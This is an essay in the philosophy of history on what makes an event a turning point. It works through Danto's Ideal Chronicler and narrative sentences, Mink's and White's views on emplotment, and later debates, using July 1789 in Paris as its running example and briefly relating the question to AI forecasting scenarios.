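# Narrative, Hindsight and Turning Points in Histories and AI Scenarios

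## Events, chronicles, stories and turning points

In the writing of history, a turning point is an event, or a short period, after which things took a lasting new direction that they would not otherwise have taken. Historians use turning points to divide the past into eras, sociologists look for them in careers and family lives, and financial analysts look for them in prices. Since the 1960s, philosophers of history have argued over what a turning point is. Some hold that an event becomes one only through what happens later, and others that it does so only inside a story somebody tells. Their critics answer that people sometimes make turning points knowingly and recognize them as they live through them. The argument now has a practical side, because some forecasters of advanced AI write their forecasts as histories of the future and choose the decisive moment in advance.

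Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a list of events and a story about them, which is easiest to see when both cover the same week.

### One week in Paris

A chronicle is a dated list of events whose writer makes no reference to anything later. Here is one for Paris in July 1789:

- **11 July.** The king, Louis XVI, dismisses his finance minister, Jacques Necker.
- **12 July.** The news reaches Paris. Crowds march with busts of Necker and clash with a royal cavalry regiment.
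- **13 July.** The electors of Paris agree to raise a militia of 48,000 men. A crowd loots the convent of Saint-Lazare and takes away its grain.
- **14 July.** A crowd gathers at the Bastille, a royal fortress and prison, and demands gunpowder. Shooting starts in the early afternoon. The governor opens the gates at about half past five. Seven prisoners are inside. The crowd kills the governor.
- **15 July.** The king gives way and agrees to send his regiments back to the frontiers.
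- **16 July.** Necker returns to office.
- **17 July.** The king comes to Paris and accepts a blue-and-red cockade, the badge of the new militia, from the new mayor.

And here is a story, with a beginning, a turning point and an end:

> The French Revolution opened with a blunder by Louis XVI, who dismissed his popular finance minister and so set off the rising that would destroy him. The turning point came on 14 July, when the people of Paris took the Bastille. Until that afternoon the king could still have broken the new National Assembly by force. Now he had lost his capital, and he never won it back. Three days later he accepted the city's colours, and Lafayette soon added white to them to make the tricolour. The republic, which kept that flag, beheaded him in January 1793.

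Some of these words could not have been written on 14 July. "Would destroy him", "soon added" and "in January 1793" all refer to later events. Other references are less obvious. "Opened" seems to describe July, but it implies that more followed, and "the French Revolution" names ten years of events. (People were calling the week's events a revolution within days, but they cannot have meant the whole decade.) "Never" covers the rest of the king's life. The philosopher Arthur Danto called any sentence that describes one event by referring to a later one a "narrative sentence", and the story contains many of them.

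The remark that the king could still have used force, by contrast, required no knowledge of 1793. It is a claim about what was possible at the time, and whether or not it was true, a Parisian could have written it that day in the present tense. Deputies at Versailles did fear a royalist coup.

The story also leaves out two things on the list, the grain at Saint-Lazare and Necker's return to office. Necker's return complicates the story a little, because it means that the king had undone his blunder within the week. The list is partly a product of hindsight too, since whoever picked these seven days already knew that they mattered. Even the death toll that histories usually give, ninety-eight attackers, includes men who later died of their wounds, so nobody could have recorded it on the night of the 14th.

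In his essay on the value of narrativity, the historian and theorist Hayden White distinguished annals, which are bare lists, from chronicles, which come closer to telling a story, and both from full historical narrative. The list above would count as annals. In his account, a full narrative adds a plot and a closure that the writer imposes on open-ended events, out of a wish for real life to have the coherence of an imagined one. The two versions above support him at least about endings. The list just stops on 17 July, while the story has an ending that determines the choice of nearly everything before it. It is harder to say whether the turning point is also imposed in White's sense.

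### Before, after and otherwise

A turning point is an event that meets three conditions. Things had a direction before it, they took a different and lasting direction after it, and they would not have gone that way without it.

*Turning points* (2008), a post on the blog *Understanding Society*, expresses much the same idea in symbols. Until a time T, things follow a pattern P and might have continued to do so. After T they follow a pattern P′, and once P′ is in place, it is much harder to return to P. Because of that last condition, "lasting" means that something holds the new pattern in place, not only that the pattern continues for a long time.

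Many events that looked like turning points fail on this count, so how dramatic an event seems at the time is weak evidence that it is one. The same post gives the example of Nguyen Van Thieu, who took office in South Vietnam in 1967 amid announcements of a new era, but the old policies continued. The Miller Center's *The unbearable lightness of foresight*, which draws on research into financial crises, lists two dramatic events that were not inflections: the stock market crash of October 1987 and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

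The "before" can also be a problem, because an established direction may already include changes. *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories* (Legewie and Tucci, 2019) distinguishes turning points from what sociologists call transitions. Leaving school for a job is a transition, because life changes a good deal but along an expected path. Dropping out of school without a certificate may or may not change the direction of a person's life.

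The Bastille is a good test case for dependence. The prison was expensive to run and nearly empty, and officials had decided shortly before the rising to replace it with an open public space. The storming brought the demolition forward, but the building was coming down anyway. So 14 July was not a turning point in the history of the building, even if it was one in the history of the monarchy. An event is always a turning point for some particular thing, so it can pass the test for one thing and fail it for another.

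No chronicle, however long, can establish that later events depended on a turning point. A list of events up to 1799 would show that France took a new direction and kept to it, but not what would have happened if the crowd had gone home in July 1789. Someone has to argue for that from other evidence, as political scientists routinely do. García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, group turning points, watersheds and critical junctures together as "critical events", which have large consequences for how a case develops later. One of their examples is the choice of coalition partner by liberal parties in interwar Europe. Explaining later developments by that choice implies, on the usual understanding of explanation, that a different partner would have led to a different outcome.

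### Abbott and the second moment

In *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997), later a chapter of his book *Time Matters* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Abbott treats a turning point in the simplest case as a maximum or minimum of a mathematical function, where a curve changes from rising to falling or from falling to rising. As Legewie and Tucci explain, this means that a researcher needs observations separated in time, and can identify a turning point only in hindsight, once enough time has passed to show whether a new trajectory has begun.

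Suppose a share closes at 100 on Monday, 104 on Tuesday and 107 on Wednesday. A closing price is a local peak if it is higher than the closing prices on the day before and the day after, so on Wednesday night we can't yet tell whether 107 is a peak. It is a peak if the share closes at 103 on Thursday but not if it closes at 111, even though everything up to Wednesday night is the same in both cases. Identifying a peak therefore requires at least one later price, as well as the price on the day and the earlier prices that show the share was rising.

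Abbott then extends the idea from peaks to bends. A 2021 post on the blog *Limited Inc*, *turning points*, quotes a passage from the book in which he says a turning point is distinctive because the turn "contrasts with a relative straightness outside", both before and after. The passage also contains his best-known argument, that if analysts could find turning points from the past and present alone, their algorithms could beat the stock market. He says they cannot because the definition of a turning point refers to the future.

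Abbott's argument shows that being a turning point depends on what happens afterwards, but how well anyone can predict that varies from one subject to another. The winter solstice, the day on which daylight stops shrinking, is a minimum in exactly Abbott's sense, and its definition refers to the days that follow. Astronomers can still name its date centuries ahead because they have a reliable law of motion. There is no such law for share prices, and if a peak could be recognized from some sign, traders would sell on that sign and so move the peak. Few other parts of history have so many people paid to act on such signs, and so to remove the evidence.

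Legewie and Tucci identify a weakness in the formal approach that the solstice also illustrates. A maximum may be part of a cycle, in which case nothing lasting has changed. They add that some profound changes, such as a move to a quite different occupation, have no high or low point at all. Abbott's criterion makes the before and after precise, but a curve, like a chronicle, doesn't show whether the change depended on any particular event, so the "otherwise" has to be argued separately.

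### Three claims that people run together

People often say that nobody can recognize a turning point while it is happening. They may mean that nobody yet knows the event is a turning point, that there is not yet a fact about whether it is one, or that the storyteller makes it one. These claims have different consequences, and one can accept any of them while rejecting the others.

In a hockey match that ends 1–0, the puck may have crossed the line in a first-period scramble without anyone seeing it. The goal was then a fact that nobody knew, and a better camera would have revealed it. But no camera could have shown during the first period that it was the *winning* goal, because that only became true when the match ended without another. Afterwards, one commentator says the goal was the turning point, and another says it was a save in the last minutes. Both have watched the whole recording,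 and there may be nothing more on it that could settle their disagreement.

The same three possibilities exist for 14 July. Perhaps the king had already lost Paris that evening and had not yet heard. Perhaps the matter was still open, since thousands of royal troops remained around the city and he had yet to decide what to do with them. In that case, even a complete account of the day would not have included the turning point. Or the turning point may depend on how historians tell the story. The historian Ian Davidson, for example, thinks the king's capitulation to the commoners' deputies at Versailles has a better claim to be the Revolution's founding event. But he argues this because those deputies did much to steer the Revolution for the next three years. Evidence can support or undermine that causal claim, so the existence of rival turning points does not by itself show that historians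 can choose freely between them.

Different evidence would also be needed to refute each claim. One person who recognised a turning point on the day, for good reasons, would refute the claim that turning points are always unknown at the time. Her case would not refute the claim that they are not yet facts, because she might have made a good prediction. Refuting either claim would have no bearing on whether storytellers supply turning points.

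Writers on turning points move easily between saying that we can't recognize one as it happens, that it is a narrative device, and that identifying one is an act of interpretation. The *Understanding Society* post says we can't know that we are at a turning point, then calls the turning point a "narrative device". In *Swerve, Trope, Peripety*, the literary scholar Robert Tally writes that a turning point cannot be known as it happens and that it functions within a narrative we produce in retrospect. Texas State University's *Turning Points As Interpretive Acts* reports his further view that identifying a turning point is an act of interpretation. The post and Tally both invoke Hegel's owl of Minerva, which takes flight at dusk. Hegel's image is about when understanding arrives, so it fits the claim that we can't recognize turning points as they happen but doesn't support the claim that storytellers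 create them.

Abbott shows that the claims don't have to be true together. He calls turning points "narrative" in character, meaning that they have a before and an after, whether or not an author is involved. He says that this character appears just as strongly in quantitative work, and Legewie and Tucci point out that his formal criteria do not necessarily require interpretation by either the researcher or the subject. Under these criteria, a computer could find Wednesday's peak on Thursday night.

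Other sociologists let the teller decide. Legewie and Tucci describe a 1991 study of military service in which Elder, Gimbel and Ivie asked people to list five turning points in their lives. Education, marriage and war came up often. In their own interviews in Germany, Legewie and Tucci avoided the question because they thought it primes the answers, and asked people to tell their life stories first. They did not measure this effect, but it is plausible that people asked for five turning points will look for enough events to fill the list.

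### Why AI scenarios raise the question

An AI scenario is a detailed account of one way AI development might go, written to inform forecasts or decisions. Some scenarios proceed by dates, as a history would, and arrive at a moment on which the rest depends. AI 2027, for example, labels such a moment a "Branch point" and splits there into different endings. Scenario writers decide what follows the moment, so they can satisfy all three parts of the definition by stipulation. Their readers, like a Parisian on 13 July 1789, don't know what will actually follow. If turning points are merely hard to recognise, a writer who names one in advance is making a forecast, and readers can ask how good the evidence for it is. If no fact makes a moment a turning point until later, the label is conditional on everything the writer has put after it. If the storyteller supplies the turning point, other writers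 with the same evidence could have put it elsewhere or left it out.

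## Danto's argument that significance depends on later events

Arthur Danto, who taught philosophy at Columbia University, argued that historians need hindsight to state some truths about the past. In his 1962 article "Narrative Sentences", and again in his book *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), he claimed that an observer who knew everything about 1618 at the end of that year would still be unable to state some simple truths about it. Philosophers of history still work from this argument, though they disagree about how much it proves. Van den Akker (2025) gives narrative sentences special attention in *Knowledge and Narrative*.

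### The Ideal Chronicler

Danto argued that a historian can have historical knowledge of an event only from a later time, and that witnessing the event is no substitute. Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, explains that Danto wanted to reverse the complaint that historians suffer from arriving late. According to that complaint, a historian who had stood on Bosworth Field on 22 August 1485 would have been better placed, because they could have watched Henry VII win and would not need to trust documents.

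Danto makes his case by imagining a perfect eyewitness, the Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, "even in other minds", and writes it all down instantly and accurately. The result is the Ideal Chronicle. The Chronicler's one limitation is that he does not know the future. Danto pictures the past as a container that grows longer at the front, and the Chronicler works at its "forward rim".

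The Chronicle's entry for 23 May 1618 records that Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a castle window. It gives the height of the fall, what each man shouted, and what each noble hoped for and feared. It also covers every garrison, treasury and private intention in Europe that day. It does not contain the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", although that sentence is true and is about 1618.

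The Chronicler could not supply the sentence by observing 1618 more closely, because its truth depends on an event of 1648. Suppose two histories are identical until the end of 1618. In one, the fighting goes on until 1648, and in the other, the emperor and the Bohemians settle after two years. The entries for 1618 are word for word the same in both, but the sentence is true only in the history with the long war. The entries therefore cannot determine whether it is true, even though they contain every detail of 1618.

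Put this way, the argument depends on an assumption, which is that nobody could work out from the state of Europe in 1618 which of the two histories would follow. If there were a law of wars as reliable as the one that lets astronomers date a solstice in advance, a Chronicler who knew it could have written "The Thirty Years War begins" on the day. Roth (2017), in *Essentially narrative explanations*, builds the assumption into his account of narrative sentences. They state truths about a time that nobody could know at that time, or predict from what anyone could then have known. (Danto had further arguments against people who claim to know the course of history in advance.)

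The argument also doesn't make the Chronicle useless to historians. Haddock points out that a Chronicle that runs to the present day has entries for both 1618 and 1648, which a historian could put together. It lacks any record of what followed only for the most recent events. So a complete set of eyewitness reports could support the sentence about the war if they continued for thirty years.

### The form of a narrative sentence

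In Danto's words, narrative sentences "refer to at least two time-separated events" but describe only the earliest of them. A narrative sentence

- is about an event E₁, at time t₁;
- refers to another event E₂, at a later time t₂;
- is true only if both events occur, and stand in whatever relation the sentence states.

Without a reliable prediction, then, nobody can know that the sentence is true before t₂, however much they know about t₁.

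In the case of the Thirty Years War, t₁ is 1618 and t₂ is 1648. The Chronicler could have described the same event earlier in other terms, writing "Bohemian nobles have rebelled" within days and "a war has begun" once armies had taken the field. The Chronicler could not have called it the start of the Thirty Years War until the peace, because that name includes the war's length.

Newton's birth is a slightly different case. On Christmas Day 1642, by the English calendar, the Chronicler records that Hannah Newton of Woolsthorpe in Lincolnshire has had a son. He cannot record that the author of the *Principia* has been born, because Newton did not publish the book until 1687. But the sentence "The author of the *Principia* was born in 1642" does not mean that the birth changed the direction of science. It identifies a baby by something he did at forty-four. The Finnish philosopher Veli Virmajoki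 makes the general point in a blog post, *Fixity of the Past. The Past Changes but Events Dont*, that how we refer to a thing is independent of what is true of it. People can use "the man who built the atomic bomb" to refer to Einstein, who did not build it.

So a narrative sentence can simply attach a later label to an earlier event. Calling an event a turning point also implies that later events depended on it. Danto's argument covers such claims too, because he counted every statement about causes as a narrative sentence. He wrote that the Chronicler could not use the words "is a cause of". A Chronicle of July 1789 would therefore record every order and every shot, but would never state that one event caused another.

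The later event can come very soon after the earlier one or long after it. The table adds three examples: one about a match, from Haddock; one about Ronald Reagan, from Roth's 2017 article; and one of Danto's own, which Roth (2012) discusses in *The Pasts*.

| Sentence | Earlier event | Later event |
|---|---|---|
| "Striking the match lit it" | The strike | The flame, a moment later |
| "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" | The revolt in Bohemia, 1618 | The end of the war, 1648 |
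| "The 40th President of the United States starred in *Bedtime for Bonzo*" | The film, 1951 | Reagan takes office, 1981 |
| "The author of the *Principia* was born in 1642" | A birth in Lincolnshire, 1642 | Newton publishes the book, 1687 |
| "Aristarchus anticipated Copernicus" | Aristarchus puts the sun at the centre, about 270 BC | Copernicus publishes his theory, 1543 |

Anyone who strikes a match knows almost at once what the strike caused. So a turning point isn't very hard to recognise merely because its description refers to a later event. The difficulty depends on how long the later event takes to happen and how well people can guess it in the meantime.

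The match also raises a difficulty for the Chronicle. To say that someone rang a bell is to say that she did something, such as pulling a cord, and that the bell then rang. By Danto's definition that looks like a narrative sentence, and so do most reports of what people did. Danto noticed this and replied that the Chronicler could use the present progressive. "She is writing a book" can be true even if she never finishes one, so its truth doesn't depend on a later event. Haddock, who takes the argument from the philosopher Michael Thompson, doubts that this helps. The Chronicle is a record of particular events, and a sentence about an action still under way may not describe any particular, completed event. If that is right, the Chronicler cannot describe actions at all, and cannot even record that "the nobles threw the governors out of the window" until the governors are outside. Haddock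 admits that the argument isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a record without any hindsight may contain very little history.

### Descriptions that wait for a concept

Louis Mink, an American philosopher of history, thought Danto had found only one of the reasons why some descriptions of an event are unavailable until later. The preprint *What did Danto show?* (Northcott, 2026) summarises what Mink added in 1968. Mink divided descriptions of events into five types, three of which are unavailable when the event happens. One is Danto's narrative sentences. Another needs methods of investigation that do not exist yet, as in Mink's example "Richard II died of a coronary embolism". The third needs concepts that nobody has yet. Mink thought that missing concepts limit historical knowledge as strongly as events that have not happened yet, because nobody can tell a story in terms of "concepts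 which we do not yet possess".

Northcott illustrates this with three examples. In 1831 the young Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales. Neither man noticed the scored rocks, perched boulders and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that a house burnt down by fire did not tell its story more plainly than the valley did. Astronomers also took photographs that included black holes before anyone had the idea of a black hole. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, people who suffered it could not give what may have been the best explanation of what was happening to them.

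None of these cases depends on a later event. The glacier had come and gone long before 1831, and a visitor with the right theory could have recognised the signs of it in the valley on the spot. No theory of that kind would have shown an observer in Prague in 1618 the significance of what was happening, or at least nobody has found one since. If Mink is right, a turning point may go unrecognised either because the later events that would make it one have not happened yet, or because they have happened but nobody has a word for the change.

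Mink also wrote that we may be able to predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many people will leave, when, or where they will go. Every event may be predictable under some description but is unpredictable under others, so nobody can say whether an event was foreseeable without specifying the description. For example, a well-informed courtier of 1618 might have expected a war without expecting one that lasted until 1648.

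### Whether past events change

Danto concluded only that descriptions of the past keep accumulating while the events stay as they were. Some of his phrases suggest more. He wrote that describing an event completely would mean placing it in all the right stories, and that there is "an element of sheer arbitrariness" in how people organise stories. But Roth reports that Danto did not intend an antirealist conclusion, which would deny that the past exists independently of us.

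In "The Nonfixity of the Historical Past" (1997), David Weberman went further than Danto and argued that past events themselves change as time passes, along with our descriptions of them. First Things' *Nonfixity of past*, a short summary of the paper, describes their disagreement as one between a claim about knowledge and a claim about what exists. On Weberman's view, what happened in Prague acquired a new property when the war reached its thirtieth year. According to First Things' *Changing past and realism*, Weberman thinks Danto wanted to keep past events independent of our minds and therefore excluded all their relations to other events from "the past itself". Weberman thinks this was unnecessary and that his own view is compatible with realism.

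Weberman does leave something fixed, which he calls the skeletal past. It consists of the parts of an event that don't depend on its later history, such as the bodies, the window and the fall. But he concedes, in a passage that Roth quotes, that there are probably no criteria for how thin a description has to be to belong to the skeleton. Verbs of action show why, since even "threw" describes a movement of the arms by what it led to.

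Virmajoki (2025) makes the most direct attack on this way of talking in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*. He argues that Danto's thought experiment confuses the properties of events with the relations between them, and so establishes only trivial points. A man becomes a father when his first child is born, but fatherhood is a relation between two people, and the birth does not alter him as a new scar would. Similarly, "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" states a relation between 1618 and the decades that followed. In his blog post, Virmajoki compares saying that an event gains a property when a later event occurs to saying that the Earth gains the property of being 384,400 kilometres from the Moon at the place where the Moon is. The Chronicler lacks these truths because Danto's set-up does not let him record relations across time. And since every explanation connects one thing with another,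 the Chronicle would be missing explanations on any theory of explanation.

Paul Roth, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, defended the argument in the journal *Synthese* in 2026, and Virmajoki answered him in a preprint, *Philosophy of History Confusing Properties, Relations, Truth, and Knowledge* (2026). By Virmajoki's account, Roth accused him of contradiction because Virmajoki seemed both to accept and to deny that the war began in 1618. Roth then offered a proof by substitution. Philadelphia dates from 1682, and Philadelphia is the city that served as the first capital of the United States, so the city that served as the first capital of the United States dates from 1682. This conclusion is a true narrative sentence. Virmajoki accepts every step, but he objects that swapping one name for another preserves truth without turning a relation into a property.

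This seems right, and it weakens Weberman's position more than Danto's. We can say everything we want to about 1618 and 1648 without supposing that the events of 1618 changed thirty years later. But Danto's point about knowledge still holds, as Virmajoki himself says, because nobody can observe a relation to an event that has not happened. Virmajoki may be too quick to call the result trivial, since it was new to anyone who thought of the perfect historian as a perfect eyewitness.

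The exchange does expose a weakness in a stronger claim that people often attach to Danto's argument, that in 1618 there was *no fact* about whether the Thirty Years War had begun. Danto believed this because he held that statements about the future are neither true nor false until the time comes. Haddock objects that Danto never argues for this view and only presents it as how we commonly think about time. Virmajoki prefers the logician Gottlob Frege's view that a complete thought, with its date included, is true timelessly. On this view, it was already true in 1618 that a thirty-year war was beginning, although nobody could have known it, and the only goal of a 1–0 match is the winning goal from the moment the puck crosses the line. Imagining the Ideal Chronicler doesn't settle whether Danto or Frege is right, because his record would be the same on either view.

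### What historians add

Roth goes further than Danto or Weberman. In *The Pasts* he defends what he calls irrealism, the view that people make pasts rather than find them. He argues that there is no war or revolution to study until people classify what happened as one. Nothing guarantees a single correct classification, so he concludes that there is more than one past. Claims about the past must still fit experience, and they face the same tests as any other empirical theory.

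In his 2017 article, Roth argues that some events can be explained only by a narrative. Many other stories explain things that we could also explain without a story. Roth takes an example from Carl Hempel, who held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws. If a radiator bursts on a cold night because the owner forgot the antifreeze, we can replace that story with some facts about water and a law about freezing. But in 1951 nobody could have predicted that the star of *Bedtime for Bonzo* would become president. The fact to be explained, that a future president starred in the film, did not exist until he became president, and no law connects film careers with the presidency. Roth concludes that we can explain it only with a narrative that sets out the steps from his film career to the presidency.

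Danto distinguishes these cases from ordinary ignorance. People who lived through the plagues of the fourteenth century did not know which disease they had, but there was already a fact about which one it was. Even with a modern laboratory, they could not have known that the Black Death had begun, because the event with that name took shape only later.

In *Past Facts and the Nature of History*, Adrian Currie and Daniel Swaim (2021) accept much of this but reject the conclusion that historians create the facts. They use an example from biology, in which a few animals from a mainland population reach an island. If the island sinks or the animals die out, the arrival is of no great interest. If their descendants become a new species, the arrival was the start of a speciation event, and if that species later gives rise to many more, it was also the start of what biologists call a radiation.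 Currie and Swaim call such properties dynamic. A property that an event *e* has at t₁ is dynamic if it depends on another event at a later time t₂. Once the later event has happened, the property is settled.

Biologists play no part in this. "The species do not care whether biologists notice them", Currie and Swaim write, and they make the same point about Reagan. The voters of 1980 made it true that a future president had once worked in television, and no historian had to confirm it. Currie and Swaim argue that Roth faces a dilemma. If the historian replaces the later events as the source of the new fact, Roth cannot make sense of what historians actually do, which includes arguing with one another about what happened. If the new fact needs both the later events and a historian, then the historian is unnecessary. Roth replied with Fons Dewulf, and Swaim and Currie answered them in *Minimal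 Metaphysics vs. Maximal Semantics*, remarking that work like Roth's often makes them feel that the two sides are talking past each other.

Turning points are much like speciation. Whether the monarchy ever recovered Paris after 14 July 1789 depended on the king, his troops and the Parisians, not on later writers. Roth is right that a writer has to choose what an event is a turning point for and how long a change must hold before it counts as lasting. But once the writer has made those choices, what happened determines whether the event was a turning point, so Currie and Swaim seem to have the stronger argument.

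### Whether history is special

Danto thought he had found a "differentiating feature of historical knowledge". Robert Northcott denies this in a preprint dated June 2026. He accepts the thought experiment, including Danto's view that the future is not yet settled, but concludes that the experiment shows very little about history in particular.

People who cannot explain something usually lack information about the present, but in Danto's cases they have all of it and still cannot explain. Northcott calls this "explanatory trickiness" and traces it to two causes, either of which is enough on its own. The first, which he calls metaphysical indeterminacy, is that the later event has not happened and nothing yet settles whether it will. The second, which is Mink's, is that nobody has invented the necessary concept. Explaining Darwin's valley and the astronomical photographs took only a new concept.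 Explaining a biological population that has just split in two takes only time, because biologists already know what a species is. Northcott lists the Thirty Years War under both causes, presumably because the war had to end and someone had to coin the name.

Speciation is his main evidence that significance depends on later events outside history too. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1995 that you can't tell that speciation is occurring at the time it occurs. An Ideal Chronicler of the animal kingdom would record the split but couldn't know what it was the beginning of. Evolutionary biology is a historical science, so on its own this example would only extend Danto's claim to other historical sciences. The black hole example extends it further, as does any field in which researchers work with several sets of concepts and expect to need more.

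Northcott also rejects Roth's claim that such cases require narrative explanation. He uses the example of James Woodward's theory of causation, which treats one thing as a cause of another if intervening on the first would change the second. Using this theory, we can conclude that what happened at the castle in Prague caused the war, though only afterwards, and the same is true of a narrative. Northcott gives a similar answer to Mink, who thought that Danto's cases refuted Hempel. Laws are scarce in human history, but philosophers already knew that without Danto's cases. And if nobody in 1618 could describe the effect that needed explaining, that is a problem for every theory of explanation, not just Hempel's. Northcott's reply looks good when the question is whether one event depended on another, which is the part of a turning point that a chronicle can't establish. A story may be the natural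 way to present the evidence for such a claim without being what makes the claim true.

Northcott does accept that Danto's cases are unusual in one way. Normally, the more we find out about the present, the better our chance of explaining it, and complete information would guarantee success. In Danto's cases, finding out more doesn't help until the later event occurs or somebody has the new idea. But Northcott argues that this gives us no new reason to doubt what historians or scientists tell us. Nobody claimed to have good evidence for statements that were not yet true or false. And philosophers of science already know the worry that some future concept might overturn our present explanations, which Kyle Stanford calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. In Northcott's view, Danto and Mink were contrasting history with an outdated picture of science, in which each event has one standard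 description. Roth agrees that history and science are alike in this respect, and concludes that we should understand science through narrative as well.

Northcott is less convincing in his last claim, that this has little practical importance because everyone already knows that an explanation must wait if the matter is still open. People in the middle of events often do not know whether the matter is open or they are just badly informed. On the evening of 14 July 1789, a spy at Versailles would have been very useful if the king had already decided what to do with his troops, but of little use if he had not. Northcott is also writing about explanation and sets prediction aside as something historians do not usually attempt, but the people of Paris had to attempt it. Danto's argument shows that they could not have observed the outcome, but it does not settle how well they could have guessed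 it. Researchers have since tried to answer that question with diplomatic cables.

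## Mink and White on how a plot makes a turning point

Danto held that an event gets its significance from what happens later. He acknowledged an arbitrary element in how people organise stories, but Louis Mink and Hayden White gave it much more weight. They argued that two historians can accept the same events in the same order, with the same sequel, and still put the turning point in different places because they are telling different stories.

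White put the idea in symbols in his essay "The Historical Text as Literary Artifact". Take a series of events in the order in which they happened:

a, b, c, d, e

A historian turns the series into a story by giving one event a special standing, which White marks with a capital letter:

- A, b, c, d, e
- a, b, C, d, e
- a, b, c, d, E

The events and their order are the same in every line. The capital letter marks the event that the historian treats as explaining the others or showing what kind of story they form. White called a history deterministic if the capital falls on the first event, as in Rousseau's account of the origins of inequality, and apocalyptic if it falls on the last, as in Augustine's *City of God*.

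For Paris in July 1789, the letters could stand for Necker's dismissal (a), the raising of the militia (b), the fall of the Bastille (c), the king's decision to send his regiments away (d), and his acceptance of the cockade (e). If the fall of the Bastille gets the capital letter, this is the familiar story of a people's victory. If Necker's dismissal gets it, the story is about a king's blunder, and if the decision to send the regiments away gets it, the story is about a king who lost his nerve while he still had an army. A historian could write any of the three without adding or denying an event.

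White's capital letter marks an event that a historian says explains the others. The historian may mean that the event caused them, and can be wrong about that. Much of the later argument about White is over how often the capital letter stands for a causal claim.

### Grasping a story as a whole

Mink's *Historia i fikcja jako sposoby pojmowania* (1984) is a Polish translation of his 1970 essay "History and Fiction as Modes of Comprehension". The essay begins with what Mink considered an instructive mistake by the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who had compared historical understanding to following a story or a cricket match, in which the ending is promised but not yet known. Mink objected that historians already know how things turned out, and so do most of their readers. He had never heard a historian complain that knowing the fate of the Spanish Armada spoiled Garrett Mattingly's book about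 it. He thought an account of historical understanding needed to explain what it is to *have followed* a story.

Mink argues that we experience things one after another but understand them by grasping them together in a single act of mind. Suppose someone works through a long proof and forgets each premise after using it. She could still check that each step was valid, but she couldn't see that the conclusion followed from the premises. Similarly, the opening pages of Faulkner's *The Sound and the Fury* baffle first-time readers and make sense only to a reader who has the later pages in mind.

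Mink distinguished three ways of grasping things together. Theoretical comprehension brings things under a general law, as when someone who burns an old letter thinks of the burning as a case of oxidation, like the rusting of steel. Categoreal comprehension, which philosophers use more often, sorts things by a system of concepts that determines what kinds of thing there can be. Configurational comprehension places the letter in a particular set of events. Perhaps it came from a friend, and it ended a quarrel or changed a plan. Stories, whether histories or novels, depend on configurational comprehension.

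Overlapping descriptions hold together a story grasped in this way. "He sent a telegram" suggests that there is a story somewhere, but "he accepted the offer" already refers to an earlier part of it. Mink's main example is Oedipus, who kills a stranger at a crossroads after an insult. Someone who knows the whole story has nothing left to discover, and for them the dead man is at once the stranger, the king of Thebes, Oedipus's father, Jocasta's husband, and a man whose killer will one day learn whom he killed. Mink compares this to seeing a river from the air, upstream and downstream together, instead of being carried along by the current.

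A passer-by at the crossroads would have seen only a roadside killing. Danto could agree so far, since his narrative sentences also connect earlier events with later ones. But Mink thought that a person makes the connection, and a person could group the same killing with other events. In a history of Thebes, it might be one change of ruler among several.

Near the end of the essay, Mink makes his best-known claim, that stories are told and not lived. The critic Barbara Hardy had written that we dream, remember, hope and love in narrative. Mink replied that life has no beginnings, middles or ends. People meet, but a meeting is the start of a love affair only in the story they tell afterwards. Battles happen too, but Mink says, in a passage that van den Akker quotes, that they are "decisive, and ideas seminal" only "in retrospective stories". A decisive battle is a turning point, so Mink's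 claim implies that turning points exist only in stories.

Mink's examples don't quite establish this. If two friends part at a station and never meet again, the parting was their last, whether or not anybody tells the story. Nobody could have known this at the time, but that is Danto's point about hindsight, which doesn't depend on a storyteller. Mink also warned that comprehension is not knowledge. He remarked that the theory that we live on the inside of a hollow earth is as good an example of theoretical comprehension as astrophysics. So a turning point may make sense of everything around it and still be the wrong one. To show that the teller matters, Mink needed a case in which people had complete hindsight and still told different stories.

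### Two histories that do not add up

In "Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument", Mink (1978) argued that histories, because they are narratives, cannot be added together as chronicles can. Someone who has a list of events for July and another for August can join them into a list for the summer. Histories ought to combine in the same way if historians discover truths about a single past. But a narrative has its own unity, with a beginning and an end. If someone joins two narratives, the ending of one may become an episode in the middle of the other.

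Suppose one historian writes a life of Necker and another writes a history of the monarchy. Necker's recall in July 1789 may well be the high point of his life story, since his popularity then declined until he resigned the following year, but it is a detail in the history of the monarchy. Every sentence in both books could be true, yet binding them in one volume would not produce a single history with a turning point. Someone would have to write a third book and decide where the turning point goes.

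Mink also argued that a chronicle is true if every entry in it is true. A narrative could contain the same sentences, but it also makes a claim about how the events belong together, and we have no agreed procedure for checking that claim. He thought we keep overlooking this because we assume that the past contains one untold story, which historians uncover a piece at a time. He wanted to give up this assumption and keep the individual facts. In his view, only "our own disciplined imagination" makes the significance of past events determinate. James (2010), in *Louis Mink, "Postmodernism", and the Vocation of Historiography*, describes Mink as a prominent defender, from about 1970, of the view that historical narratives are imaginative constructions.

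The case of Necker is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The two books trace turning points in different things, Necker's career and the French monarchy, so they don't contradict each other. Mink's argument would be stronger if two historians had written about the same thing over the same period and still chosen different turning points.

### The four plots

White thought he had found such historians. In *Metahistory* (1973), he studied four historians (Michelet, Ranke, Tocqueville and Burckhardt) and four philosophers of history (Hegel, Marx, Nietzsche and Croce). He argued that a historian's style combines a way of arguing, a political outlook and a plot. He used the term "emplotment" for arranging events into a recognisable kind of story, and he took his four kinds from the literary critic Northrop Frye. The last column shows where White's descriptions suggest the turning point belongs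 in each plot, though he did not state this himself.

| Plot | What happens | White's example | Where the turning point tends to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | A hero struggles against the world and overcomes it | Michelet | The victory |
| Comedy | Opposing forces are reconciled, at least for a time | Ranke | The settlement |
| Tragedy | The protagonist falls, and the survivors learn the limits within which people have to live | Tocqueville | The error that leads to the fall |
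| Satire | People turn out to be captives of the world, whatever they try | Burckhardt | Nowhere, because apparent turns change little |

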